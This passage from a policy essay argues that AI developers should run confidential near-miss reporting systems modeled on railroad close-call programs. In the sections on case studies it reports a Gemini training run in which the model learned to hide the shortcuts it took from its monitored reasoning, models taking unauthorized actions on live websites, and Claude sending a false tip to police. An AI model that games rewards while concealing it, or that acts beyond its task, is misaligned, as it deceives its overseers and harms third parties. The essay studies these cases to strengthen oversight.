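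Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across these in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no other cases of similar severity.

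The fourth incident had been in the company's records for about seven months. If anyone had noticed the open connection in January, a short report would have taken far less work than searching 481 million transcripts and would have come before most of the damage.

A developer should therefore treat an event as known, and so ineligible for reporting, only once a responsible person has identified it and told the staff involved, within a fixed time. Finding a log entry later should not make an event ineligible, just as a later look at a train's event recorder does not. Automated alerts need a single rule of their own. One option is to keep an event eligible until a person has acted on the alert. Staff could then occasionally report a lapse just before being caught, but the company would still get an explanation that the log does not contain.

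### A scope for an AI developer

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including rail. They count only events as near misses and put hazards, meaning conditions within a system that could lead to such events, in a separate category. By that definition, a skipped safety test is a hazard, and a program limited to near misses would not collect it. A developer should follow Rapid City and accept reports of both events and conditions.

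Five kinds of lapse would cover most of what a review team could usefully examine:

- **Skipped or shortened evaluations.** Someone omits a planned safety test, cuts it short, or runs it on a different version of the model from the one the company releases.
- **Disabled monitoring.** A monitor, filter or alert is off, or nobody is reading its output.
- **Misconfigured training or testing.** A run uses the wrong reward, data or settings, or a test environment has a connection it should not have.
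- **Excess access.** A person or an AI agent holds permissions that the work does not require, whether or not anyone has used them.
- **Missing safety findings.** A result that bears on a decision does not reach the people making it, or reaches them in a misleading form.

The last kind is the hardest to separate from a disagreement about strategy. A workable test is whether the decision-makers had the finding when they made the decision. If a release committee read it and released the model anyway, an employee who objects needs a different channel. The event belongs in the reporting program if the finding was still in a draft folder, and the review team can ask why it hadn't reached the committee.

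Contractors and partner organizations should be able to report too. An outside partner built all the evaluations in which Anthropic's four incidents occurred, so the person best placed to spot the misconfiguration may not have worked for Anthropic.

If a developer copied the railroads' exclusion of willful violations literally, it would lose many reports about deadline pressure, which a review team should hear about. For example, a researcher who cuts a two-day evaluation to six hours to meet a launch date has broken a rule on purpose, but without wanting to harm anyone. It would be better to exclude violations intended to cause harm, deceive colleagues or bring personal benefit, which covers sabotage, falsified results and theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

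With a narrower exclusion, managers could break rules freely and file a report each time. But the program can accept a report to learn from it without promising that the next deliberate violation will go unpunished.

Developers should also count the reporting deadline from when the employee discovers the event. Railroads count 48 hours from the event itself, which works because a crew usually knows at once that it has passed a stop signal, but an error in a training run may go unnoticed for weeks.

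### Google's misplaced penalty

Google provided a good test case in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Developers read that reasoning to check what a model is doing. A penalty on it can teach the model to stop mentioning shortcuts while continuing to take them.

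That seems to have happened, according to measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Terms associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent over the run, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible, so the penalty itself probably caused the change.

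The run was small and not part of any production model. Nobody outside Google was harmed, and no reporting law would have applied. Yet anyone who looked only at how often the model mentioned cheating would have thought its behavior was improving. The people most likely to spot the mistake were those who knew the run's settings, perhaps including whoever chose them. A prompt report would let the company check whether other runs, especially those for models it plans to release, had the same setting. This event belongs in the near-miss program, under misconfigured training.

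### Claude and the police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less clear-cut cases, in which Claude took actions it should not have taken on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House.

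In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on July 18 it filled out a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The department learned of it 81 days later, on October 7, when Anthropic contacted them.

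Staff had two separate things to report. Before July 18, the setup was a hazard because it let a model act on live pages that nobody had chosen. An engineer who noticed this could have filed an ideal near-miss report. Afterwards, a police system contained a false statement, and the police needed to know quickly. A near-miss program is too slow for that. Norfolk Southern's review team meets twice a month, and its custodian first has to remove identifying details. Whoever found the tip should have told an incident team the same day, and that team should have called the Philadelphia police. The program could then have looked into why the setup allowed the tip and why it took so long to tell the police.

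### When the law requires a report

Mandatory reporting starts at a much higher level of harm. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

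- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

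The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for this, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of model weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

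Railroads can limit their programs to events below the legal reporting threshold, but an AI developer should set a lower limit. Most of what Anthropic disclosed in 2026, including intrusions into other organizations' computers, probably falls below California's threshold. Any event that affects an outside person or system should go to an incident team first, and the near-miss program should examine only its causes.

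The voluntary program should also remain separate from mandatory reporting. Wei and Heim found that few systems are meant both for learning safety lessons and for holding companies accountable, because the two aims usually call for opposite designs. People will not volunteer information to a regulator if they expect a fine. A government that wants both may therefore need several systems, each with one aim. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of aviation workers.

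C3RS is a partial exception, since FRA staff sit on the review teams. This can work because the FRA agrees in writing not to penalize the employee or the railroad for a covered event. No AI regulator has made a comparable promise, so a developer that invited a regulator onto its review team today would probably receive fewer reports.

### Where each event should go

The table applies these rules to typical events. "Incident team" means the staff who handle security breaches and other emergencies.

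| Event | Near-miss program | Incident team | Regulator or other outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team shortens a safety test that the company's published framework does not mention | Yes | No | No |
| A team skips a test that the framework promises | Yes | No | Staff may report a violation to California's Attorney General |
| A monitor was off for a week | Yes | Yes, to check what happened in the gap | Only if the check finds a reportable incident |
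| A research run penalizes written reasoning by mistake | Yes | No | No |
| An employee has unneeded access to model weights | Yes | Yes, the same day | No, if nobody misused it |
| A test environment has an open internet connection, and nothing has used it | Yes | Yes, at once | No |
| A model enters another organization's system | Yes, for causes | Yes, at once | The organization affected; possibly the EU within five days |
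| A model sends police a false tip | Yes, for causes | Yes, at once | The police, at once |
| Someone steals model weights | No | Yes, at once | The EU within five days; California within 15 if someone is hurt |
| A safety finding never reached the release committee | Yes | No | Only if it led to a reportable incident or violation |
| An employee disagrees with a release that the committee considered properly | No | No | No, unless the employee believes it is illegal or dangerous |

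Events in several rows should be reported to more than one place, and a confidential report should never delay an urgent one. Under Norfolk Southern's agreement, employees are to keep reporting unsafe conditions by the fastest means possible, and NASA must alert the railroad as soon as practicable when a report contains urgent safety information. An AI developer's custodian would need the same duty and would have to screen reports for mandatory incidents on the day they arrive. Otherwise a company could miss a two-day European deadline while the evidence sat in the custodian's inbox, and then have to argue about when it became "aware" of the incident.

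Employees should not have to work through the table themselves. Norfolk Southern encourages crews to report even when unsure whether an event qualifies, and NASA accepts reports in doubtful cases. An AI developer could likewise leave the sorting to the custodian and simply tell staff that if something is still dangerous or has affected anyone outside the company, they should call the incident team immediately and then also file a report.

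## Protecting reporters from discipline

A railroad can suspend or dismiss a locomotive engineer who admits to passing a stop signal, and it can revoke the certificate the engineer needs to work. C3RS protects reporters from both penalties, which requires one promise from the employer and another from the regulator.

### The employer's promise and the regulator's

The implementing agreement contains the employer's promise not to discipline reporters. In the Federal Railroad Administration's (FRA) 2024 agreement with Norfolk Southern, the railroad promises not to start any discipline over a covered event, not even a written warning. The FRA's promise not to seek civil penalties covers both the railroad and the employee, so the company also benefits from a report that reveals a violation.

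The certificate was harder to protect because Parts 240 and 242 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations require a railroad to revoke the certificate of any engineer or conductor who breaks certain operating rules. As Ranney and colleagues explain, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) could fine a railroad that failed to act. The agency therefore waived the requirement for each railroad that joined the program. It granted dozens of these waivers and extensions and never refused a request. In April 2026, the FRA wrote the exemption into the regulations. Since May 28, a railroad may not suspend or revoke a certificate over an event that both NASA and the review team have accepted.

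### Who is protected and how they prove it

An employee loses the protection if they file late or if the event involved excluded conduct such as drinking or sabotage. The 2026 rule also excludes accidents at road crossings.

Norfolk Southern's agreement protects only the employee who files a report. If a conductor reports that the train passed a stop signal but the engineer does not file, the railroad may still discipline the engineer on other evidence. It cannot use the conductor's report or call the conductor as a witness. Each crew member therefore has a reason to file, and the review team may get two accounts of the same event.

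Some unions would rather have one report protect the whole crew. This disagreement helped end one of the four pilots, which Ranney and colleagues call Site 4. The site's review team found that the reports contained too little information to establish causes, but national union officials were wary of requiring every crew member to report. The parties could not agree on new terms, and the railroad left the program.

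An employee proves that he or she filed a report by showing an identification strip, which NASA mails to the employee without keeping a copy. If the railroad has already opened a disciplinary case, the case stops until the strip arrives. If a manager agrees that the strip matches the event, the manager closes the case. If the manager disagrees, the review team decides, and if it sides with the employee, the railroad drops the charges and pays all lost wages. An employee who loses the strip can ask NASA for a letter, but NASA cannot guarantee one because it has no record of who reported.

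### What aviation offers

Aviation has two sets of terms for protecting reporters, and the later argument over freight rail was partly about the difference between them. The older set applies to reports that pilots and others send to NASA. Under *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a guidance document from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency waives fines and license suspensions if the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate" and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA may still make a formal finding that the person broke a rule. After such a finding, the person cannot get another waiver for any violation in the next five years.

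The newer rules govern the programs that individual companies run. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the agency takes no action on a report that the joint review committee accepts. The employee may have to complete training, but this should not appear in their personnel file. If a report mentions a colleague who has not filed one, the committee can invite that colleague to do so.

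| | Norfolk Southern pilot | Reports to NASA in aviation | Company programs in aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | No discipline for a covered event | No promise | May not use the report, but may discipline on independent evidence |
| Regulator | No fine or loss of certificate | No fine or suspension, though a finding is possible | No action on accepted reports |
| Deadline | 48 hours after the event | 10 days after the violation, or after the person learned or should have learned of it | Flexible; none if the report is the only source |
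| Deliberate violations | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded, except in some in-flight emergencies |
| Repeated violations | Protection for two known events of the same type in 12 months | No waiver within five years of a finding | Committee may exclude a repeat if it has already addressed the cause |

An AI developer should not copy the airlines' rule on independent evidence. If the company could discipline people based on its own logs, its promise not to discipline reporters would cover very little.

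The aviation wording on deliberate acts would also cause trouble at AI developers. Rotor & Wing International, a helicopter magazine, calls it "daunting" to decide what counts as inadvertent and cites a 1982 court ruling that excludes acts resulting from a purposeful choice. A researcher who shortens a safety test to meet a deadline has made such a choice and so could be denied protection.

### The freight railroads and repeated reports

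On February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, and thousands of people had to leave their homes. Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg asked the large freight railroads to join C3RS. On March 2, Ian Jefferies, who heads their trade association, replied that all seven had agreed (Jefferies, 2023).

The FRA provided the regulator's half of the protection fairly quickly, granting the certification waivers to Norfolk Southern and five other large freight railroads on August 22. Two days later, Jefferies told Buttigieg that talks with the unions over the employers' half were at an impasse.

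The dispute concerned known events, which management learns about without the report. Progressive Railroading's *AAR explains 'impasse' over Class Is joining FRA's safety reporting system* (2023) describes both positions. The railroads would protect any number of reports about unknown events, but only one known event per employee every three years. The unions would accept only a limit of three known events of the same type in three years. If an engineer ran through a switch one year and was caught speeding the next, the railroads' offer would have covered only the switch. The unions' terms would have covered both events and two more run-through switches.

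Jefferies argued that without limits on this protection, employees could break a rule, see that management knew, and file a report to escape punishment, which would make the program a form of "employment protection." Opponents often call such programs a "get out of jail free" card. Ranney and colleagues also use the phrase in describing some union members at Site 4, who they found cared too much about the immunity and put too little detail in their reports.

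Unions replied that workers would stop reporting if they feared punishment. In *Railroad giants slam the brakes on safety hotline* (Funk, 2023), Vince Verna of the engineers' union, BLET, said that "blaming the worker" was what kept people from reporting unsafe conditions. BLET (2023) accused the railroads of preferring discipline to workers' advice. Jefferies had written that most if not all close calls happened because employees didn't follow safety rules. The conductors' union, SMART-TD, had earlier said the program's core value was the belief that railroaders don't make mistakes on purpose. Both statements can be true, since people often break rules by accident.

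Jefferies also cited aviation, where he said employees could use their immunity only once every five years. This is roughly right for a pilot whom the FAA has found in violation, but a report that leads to no finding does not count toward the limit. More importantly, the five-year rule limits which penalties the government will waive and does not cover discipline by employers. The company programs, which are much closer to C3RS, set no fixed limit on how many times an employee can be protected.

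The aviation programs' test for repeats is also better than either side's proposal. The aviation committee may exclude a repeat only if it has the same cause as an earlier event and the committee has already dealt with that cause. If an engineer runs through the same switch three times in a badly lit yard, the yard may be the problem, and counting reports would penalize the engineer for the railroad's failure to fix the lights. The aviation test takes more judgment than counting, but it also gives managers a reason to make the repair.

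Norfolk Southern broke with the other railroads in January 2024 with a one-year pilot that protected each employee for two known events of the same type. That allowed more protected events per year than the unions had requested nationally, although a railroad risks less by agreeing to it for a single year. Fortune (2024) reported that the other railroads kept pushing for a limit modeled on the five-year rule. The FRA disbanded the national working group in March 2025 after concluding that more meetings were unlikely to produce results. BLET later said that, apart from Norfolk Southern's pilot, the large freight railroads had not kept their promise.

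There is little sign that people abuse the program by concealing facts, though the railroads' fear of abuse was reasonable in principle. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) considers deliberate concealment highly unlikely but still wants review teams to be able to withdraw protection when it happens. Without that power, the main remedy for one dishonest report would be for the railroad or the FRA to leave the program, which would also end protection for every honest employee.

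### When a pilot site punished people who reported

At Site 4, several disputes over whether the promise applied to particular reporters ended with management disciplining them. Trust in the program seems to have fallen, according to Ranney and colleagues. Workers' reports, which already had few details, now had fewer. The review team then struggled to find causes or suggest useful fixes. Managers complained that the FRA favored labor in these disputes.

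Discipline was probably not the only cause of the failure. Senior managers' support was uneven, the original support team did not do its job, and union members did not help carry out corrective actions. Workers' average rating of their supervisors' fairness rose from 2.7 to 3.2 during the pilot, so they may have trusted their own supervisors more while trusting the program less.

Another site, which stayed in C3RS, had a dispute over whether to discipline someone who reported several close calls in one day, and one union considered pulling out. These disputes were about individual employees, but they had wider effects because everyone else was watching to see whether the railroad would keep its word. The evaluators advise managers to settle disputes over protection in a way that encourages future reporting. This usually means giving the employee the benefit of the doubt.

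### What an AI developer can promise by itself

An AI developer can make the employer's promise today, but it must cover more than formal discipline. Norfolk Southern's agreement lists warnings, demotion and dismissal, but a manager at an AI developer can hurt a researcher in less visible ways, such as lowering a bonus, moving the researcher off an important project, restricting access to models or computing power, or giving a lukewarm reference. Equity matters especially, because someone dismissed shortly before shares vest can lose far more than a few months' wages.

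Most American employees work at will, meaning the employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. A manager barred from dismissing an engineer for a reported lapse could therefore wait a month and do so without explanation. Railroad workers have protections in their union contracts, and C3RS adds to them. A developer without a union would have to put its promise not to punish reported lapses into each employee's contract, because courts often do not enforce company policies. It would also have to give a reason for dismissing anyone who had recently filed a report.

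Contract workers also need a promise from their own employer. The 2026 rail rule requires a contracting company to sign the implementing agreement if its staff take part. An AI developer could require the same of the companies that build its evaluations, and could itself promise not to ask for a worker's removal because of a report.

Only a government can promise not to fine the company or prosecute anyone. SB 53 imposes its fines on the developer, so relief from them would matter less to an individual engineer than to the company's lawyers, who may dislike collecting written accounts of the company's violations. In aviation, the FAA addresses this concern through a separate program in which companies disclose their own violations. It can accept a disclosure even when it has already learned of the violation from an employee's report. California could create a similar program for developers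 that disclose a breach and fix it promptly. Private lawsuits would remain a risk, because neither the company nor a regulator can waive the rights of people who were harmed.

### Managers at fault and retaliation that is hard to prove

The person who decides whether a report qualifies for protection must not be someone the report could embarrass. Suppose a manager tells a team to skip a test, and a team member reports it. If the manager could rule that the omission was "deliberate" and therefore unprotected, few people would report such an instruction. Norfolk Southern gives the decision to the review team and bars senior managers from overruling management's representative on that team.

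Managers should also be protected when they report their own lapses. They often know about the deadline or staffing problem behind a mistake, and a program that protected only junior staff would mostly receive reports of junior staff's errors. The protection should not cover pressuring someone to stay silent or punishing them for reporting, because a review team doesn't need to offer immunity to find out that these acts are wrong.

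Confidentiality is the best defense against subtle retaliation, because managers cannot punish a reporter they can't identify. But when the company already knows about an event, the manager knows who was involved, and a poor performance review six months later could be retaliation or an honest judgment. The company should therefore have to justify any such decision made within a year of a report.

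The custodian could also check each quarter whether reporters had been dismissed, demoted or given a lower rating more often than other staff, using a list from the company of everyone affected. To do that it would have to keep reporters' names, which NASA deliberately does not do, and those names could leak. A developer would have to decide whether being able to detect retaliation this way is worth that risk.

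### Would the program keep concerns inside the company?

Signers of the 2024 open letter wanted the right to warn outsiders. They might fear that a reporting program would discourage such warnings by giving staff a respectable way to raise concerns internally and the company an excuse for doing nothing. An employee who has filed a report may also feel they have done enough.

A developer can guard against some of this by stating in the program's terms that staff may go to a regulator before, after or instead of using the program, and that no confidentiality agreement prevents them from doing so. But preserving existing rights is not enough. Many of the lapses the program should collect are too small for SB 53 to protect staff who disclose them, so the developer would have to give staff permission to take those to a regulator, which the law does not require.

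Copying the rail agreements too closely would make the problem worse. All parties to Norfolk Southern's agreement must keep the program's findings and recommendations confidential, even after it ends. At an AI developer, a similar clause could silence a review team member who had learned of a serious danger and watched managers ignore it. Confidentiality should cover people's identities and never stop anyone from telling a government authority about a hazard.

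Filing a near-miss report may also not give the reporter whistleblower protection. Norfolk Southern's agreement states that filing a report does not create any rights under the federal law that protects railroad whistleblowers. SB 53 protects disclosures only to certain recipients, and an outside custodian is not one of them. An employee who reported a grave danger only to the custodian might find out later that the disclosure was not protected. A developer could name the custodian as part of the anonymous process that SB 53 requires, but a court might not accept that. It would be safer for the custodian to tell reporters at once when a concern may also qualify under the act, and where to send it.

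The wording of a clause can't resolve part of the objection. In C3RS, the regulator's inspectors sit on the review team, so the government learns about the hazards even if the railroad would rather ignore them. An AI developer that set up a program alone would have no government inspectors on its review team, so staff would have good reason to keep using outside channels for anything the company was slow to fix.

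### A sample clause

Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, list ambiguous agreements among the program's weaknesses. An employee deciding whether to report should be able to read the promise in a few minutes. A developer could start from this text:

> If you report a safety event to the custodian, the company will not, because of that event, dismiss, demote or warn you, or reduce your rating, pay, equity, access or computing budget, and it will not mention the event in a reference. This promise also protects colleagues who took part in the event and answer the custodian's questions. You have ten days to report from when you realize what happened, but there is no deadline if the company knows of the event only from you. The promise does not cover acts meant to cause harm, deceive colleagues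 or bring you personal benefit, or events that injured someone or that the company must by law report as an incident. It covers knowingly departing from a procedure the first time, but not repeating any lapse after the company has dealt with its cause. The company may ask you to complete training, but will not record this in your personnel file. It will not use your report as evidence against you or anyone else, even if the promise does not apply. The review team decides whether the promise applies, and any disciplinary case stops until it has decided. If the company has already penalized you, it will restore what you lost, including equity. If the company takes any step listed in the first sentence within a year of your report, it must show that it would have done so without the event or the report. You may tell any government authority about the event at any time, without telling the company.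 The company may end this program with 30 days' notice, but everyone who reported before then keeps this protection. These terms are part of your employment contract.

The exclusion of reportable incidents is as arbitrary as the railroads' damage limit. But a company would face great pressure to dismiss someone whose lapse had led to a death, and breaking a broad promise would do more harm than keeping a narrower one. Paragraph 5 still gives that person some protection, since the company would have to justify a dismissal without using the report.

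### Two cases

An engineer switches off a monitor for an experiment and forgets to turn it back on. The engineer notices a week later, restores it, calls the incident team and files a report the same day. The engineer's manager reads the incident team's notes and starts a disciplinary case.

The clause works well here. The engineer met the deadline and meant no harm, so the review team closes the case. The logs are independent evidence of the lapse, but they don't change the outcome because the promise covers the event itself. Suppose the engineer does the same thing four months later. If the company had done nothing in the meantime, the promise would still protect the engineer. It would no longer apply if the company had added an alarm that sounds when a monitor stays off and the engineer had silenced it.

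In the second case, a manager tells a researcher to have results by morning, and the researcher cuts a two-day safety test to six hours. The company's published framework promises the full test. The researcher reports the event to the custodian and then tells California's Attorney General. Three months later, the manager gives the researcher a low rating for slow work.

The researcher broke the procedure knowingly, but for the first time and not for personal benefit, so the promise applies. The manager can get the same protection by answering the custodian's questions. If the manager refuses, the company can base discipline on the messages containing the order, but not on the researcher's report.

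The rating is harder to deal with. The company has to show that it would have given the same rating anyway, but whether work is slow is a matter of opinion, and a manager can usually find examples. The researcher would probably win if their earlier ratings were good and nobody else on the team was marked down for speed, but might not with a mixed record. The Attorney General can also seek a fine for the skipped test, however well the company treated the person who reported it.

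## Choosing who receives reports and how identities are hidden

The sample clause mostly helps staff whose lapses the company already knows about. Everyone else relies on confidentiality, which depends on the custodian. Rail and transit programs have used a statistical agency, NASA and a British nonprofit as custodians, and the three hide reporters' identities in quite different ways.

### Keeping the originals or destroying them

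The Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS), which gathers data for the US Department of Transportation, was the custodian for the first three C3RS pilots. It kept the original reports, which it could do because the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002 (CIPSEA) lets a federal statistical agency promise people that it will use what they tell it only for statistical purposes. BTS's *WMATA Close Call Program Report* (2025) lists what this promise includes. Nobody can obtain the data through a freedom of information request, and BTS may not release it to other government agencies. The data is also immune from legal process, so a court cannot order BTS to produce it. Anyone who deliberately leaks it faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

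BTS was also careful with physical copies. Ranney and colleagues describe a secure storage room at each pilot site and a laptop that was carried between the review team and BTS once a month to collect new reports, so the reports weren't sent by email.

NASA became custodian for the fourth pilot in 2011 and later took over the whole program. It removes identifying details and then destroys the original reports. NASA had considered using CIPSEA, but after consulting its lawyers and the White House budget office, it decided that the law would restrict the sharing of safety information too much. It also questioned whether voluntary reports count as "statistical" data, a reasonable doubt because a review team wants to repair a particular switch, not estimate how many are broken. BTS has nonetheless run a close call program for Washington's transit system under CIPSEA since 2013.

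Both methods have drawbacks. BTS could return to its originals to study changes over time, and its legal protection let it leave some location details in the versions it sent to review teams. Once NASA has destroyed an original, it cannot ask the reporter a new question, even if the same thing happens again a year later. But nobody can steal, leak or subpoena a destroyed file, even if the law changes.

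NASA also hoped that reports with fewer local details would lead review teams to look for problems across the whole railroad. Instead, teams often had too little information to work with. NASA now sends them a legend that restores some details, mostly track locations, and Multer and colleagues found that this greatly eased the problem. The public version of each report leaves those details out.

### CIRAS and the Washington Metro

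CIRAS, the British scheme that began at ScotRail, is now a nonprofit owned by the Rail Safety and Standards Board, the rail industry's safety body. Its members fund it, according to Wikipedia's *Confidential Incident Reporting & Analysis System*. Some did not join by choice, because every mainline rail company had to belong to a confidential reporting system after the Paddington crash, as CIRAS's *Representatives' Handbook* (2016) explains.

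Anyone who works in transport can report to CIRAS about any company, including a client or a contractor, according to RSSB's *Confidential Reporting (CIRAS)*. The same rule would suit AI development, where outside firms build some of the evaluations. CIRAS passes the concern to the company without the reporter's name, then tells the reporter how the company responded. NASA could not tell reporters how a railroad responded, because by the time the railroad has chosen a fix, NASA no longer knows who reported the problem.

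Reporters to CIRAS rely mainly on its own promise of confidentiality. *Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis System for the U.K. Rail Industry*, written about three years after the decision to create a national scheme, stated that nobody had breached that confidentiality. This is the scheme's own account and covers only its early years.

The Washington Metro program followed a 2009 collision between two trains near Fort Totten station. It opened to rail staff in 2013 and to bus staff in 2016. Metro pays BTS to run it. Employees report online or by telephone, and can report events they experienced, saw or know about directly. BTS also analyzes the causes of each event and sits on the review team with managers and union representatives, where it takes the place of the federal inspector in C3RS. AI developers have no federal inspectors to call on, so they may find Metro's team easier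 to copy. Team members sign confidentiality agreements, and the criminal penalties for leaks apply to the data they see.

| Program | Who pays | What hides the reporter | Who may report | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3RS, with NASA as custodian | Federal Railroad Administration | NASA removes details and destroys originals | Staff covered by their railroad's agreement | A searchable public database of edited reports, newsletters, alerts and monthly counts |
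| Washington Metro, with BTS as custodian | Washington Metro | CIPSEA | Members of the unions that signed the agreement | Occasional reports on totals, causes and fixes |
| CIRAS | Member companies | CIRAS's promise | Anyone working in transport | Trends and lessons for members |

Strong legal protection has not brought Metro many reports. BTS counted a little over 275 in 12 years. BTS withheld the number of bus reports for 2024 because it was so small that it might have helped someone identify a reporter.

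An AI developer should be able to afford a custodian for its reports. Railway Age's *NASA Awards $38.4MM Contract to Support C3RS* describes a contract worth up to $38.4 million, or about $7.5 million a year, that runs to April 2029 and covers both the rail system and the much larger aviation one. The greater risk is that a custodian paid by one developer will want to please it. The developer could reduce this risk by paying several years' fees in advance and giving up the right to cancel over an unwelcome report.

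### What NASA does with a report

An employee who files online immediately gets a verification code, but this is not the identification strip that proves to a manager that the employee filed a report. Two analysts then read the report separately within five working days, according to NASA's *Confidentiality*. Each analyst has more than ten years of rail experience, according to NASA's *Tips for Excellent Reporting to C³RS*.

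According to Multer and colleagues, NASA then holds the report for ten days in case another crew member writes about the same event. If details are missing, NASA telephones the reporter twice. If nobody answers, it sends a letter and allows another ten days for a reply. The review team receives the report at least 30 days after the employee files it, and the whole process can take 90 days. NASA shortened some of these steps in 2024 but could not tell the evaluators how much time this had saved.

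Reporters answer only about 50 to 60 percent of follow-up calls. The calls come from an unknown number, sometimes while the employee is at work or asleep, and some people don't trust them. Metro-North, a commuter railroad in the New York area that trains its staff to expect the calls, reached an answer rate of 62 percent. An AI developer's custodian could avoid most of these problems by using a secure written channel. OpenAI and Anthropic already have anonymous lines that allow replies.

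NASA uses an invented example to show how it edits a report. An engineer enters a 30 mph restriction at milepost 100 at 32 mph, after misjudging the braking distance. The public version replaces the train number, the stations, the milepost and the speeds with letters, but includes a note that the train was 2 mph too fast. A reader can still learn that an engineer braked too late, but can't check whether the warning sign at milepost 100 was hard to see or work out how much the train had to slow down.

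### Delay when software changes every day

The 30-day hold exists to protect the reporter. A manager who reads about a speeding train the next morning can easily find out who drove it, but if the report arrives a month later with the date removed, it may match dozens of trips.

The hold also makes reports less useful. At a 2023 workshop, people from the rail program complained that reports took 60 to 120 days to reach the review team, and that railroads had sometimes fixed the problem by then. For urgent dangers, NASA sends a "carrier heads up," but this can take up to five days, and NASA decides which events qualify without asking railroads what worries them most.

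AI developers would suffer more from the same delays. Suppose a faulty setting turns off a monitor, and engineers copy the setting into a new training run every night. It will affect 30 runs before the shortest hold ends and 90 before the longest ends. Even an urgent notice could arrive five runs late. By then, the team may also have deleted the settings file that would explain the mistake.

Delaying a report would protect an engineer less than it protects a train crew. The delay hides when somebody filed the report, but the developer can still work out which event it describes by searching its records for every run without a monitor, and that search works as well after a month as after a day.

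It would be better to send the warning before the full account. On the day a report arrives, the custodian could tell the developer only to check that monitors are on in all current runs. It could send the full account a week or two later, together with others so that its arrival doesn't reveal when the engineer wrote it. A warning about an obscure tool that three people use would still point to those three. The custodian should tell the reporter before sending such a warning, but should not need the reporter's consent if the danger is serious.

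### When the workforce is too small to hide in

A railroad with 15 employees may have one crew on duty at night. If a report mentions a night shift, or even the reporter's type of job, the manager can tell who wrote it. Review team members at very small railroads told Multer and colleagues that this is a problem even for unknown events. Employees may fear that a manager who identifies them will find something else to punish them for.

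The Federal Railroad Administration tried moving the review team outside the railroad. Its *C3RS Demonstration with SLSI Serving in the Role of the Peer Review Team* (2024) describes a trial with four small railroads that began in February 2023. NASA removed identifying details as usual, including the name of the railroad, and sent the reports to the Short Line Safety Institute, a body that works with small railroads on safety culture. The institute looked for causes and sent its advice to all four railroads in a newsletter.

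NASA processed nine reports in the first year. The institute's reviewers didn't know which railroad a report came from, so they didn't know which operating rules applied to the crew. Their advice was often too general to act on, and a railroad couldn't tell whether the problem was its own. The reviewers also couldn't easily find out whether anyone had followed the advice.

Nine reports are too few to judge the idea, but the difficulty would probably remain even with ninety. By contrast, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) found that local review teams at a large freight railroad could often identify causes from reports with little detail because they knew the terminal well.

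The trial combined two protections that can be used separately. Taking the review away from the employer's managers protects the reporter. Hiding the employer's name from the reviewers adds little further protection if they have promised not to identify anyone, and it makes their work much harder. An AI developer with a very small safety team could use outside reviewers who know the company and its systems well and who send managers only the proposed fix.

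### How many people could have written the report?

Even large AI developers have small teams. In this invented example, an evaluation engineer on the biosecurity team works on Model B. On March 12, the engineer discovers that a test meant to measure what the model could do without its safety filter ran with the filter on. The resulting score made the model look less dangerous than it is, and the release committee already has it.

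The custodian removes one detail at a time. Each row of the table also leaves out everything removed in the rows above it.

| Detail removed | Who could have written the report | Number of people | What the review team loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The biosecurity team's engineer for Model B | 1 | Nothing |
| Team and type of test | Evaluation engineers testing Model B that day | 5 | How serious an error in this test would be |
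| Date | Evaluation engineers who tested Model B this year | 14 | Which run to examine, and what changed just before it |
| Model | All evaluation engineers | 40 | Which release decision rests on a wrong score |
| Role | Everyone who can open test results | 300 | Who was in a position to catch the mistake |

The last version is quite safe for the engineer but almost useless to the company, which learns only that someone, at some point, ran an unspecified test with a filter on.

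The order in which the custodian removes details matters a lot. After removing the team and the date, the custodian could remove the role and keep the model. If 90 people can open Model B's test results, the engineer is one of 90 possible reporters instead of one of 40, and the review team can still warn the right committee. A custodian could calculate the actual numbers from a staff list and access permissions. It should show the reporter the edited text and the number of possible reporters before it sends anything.

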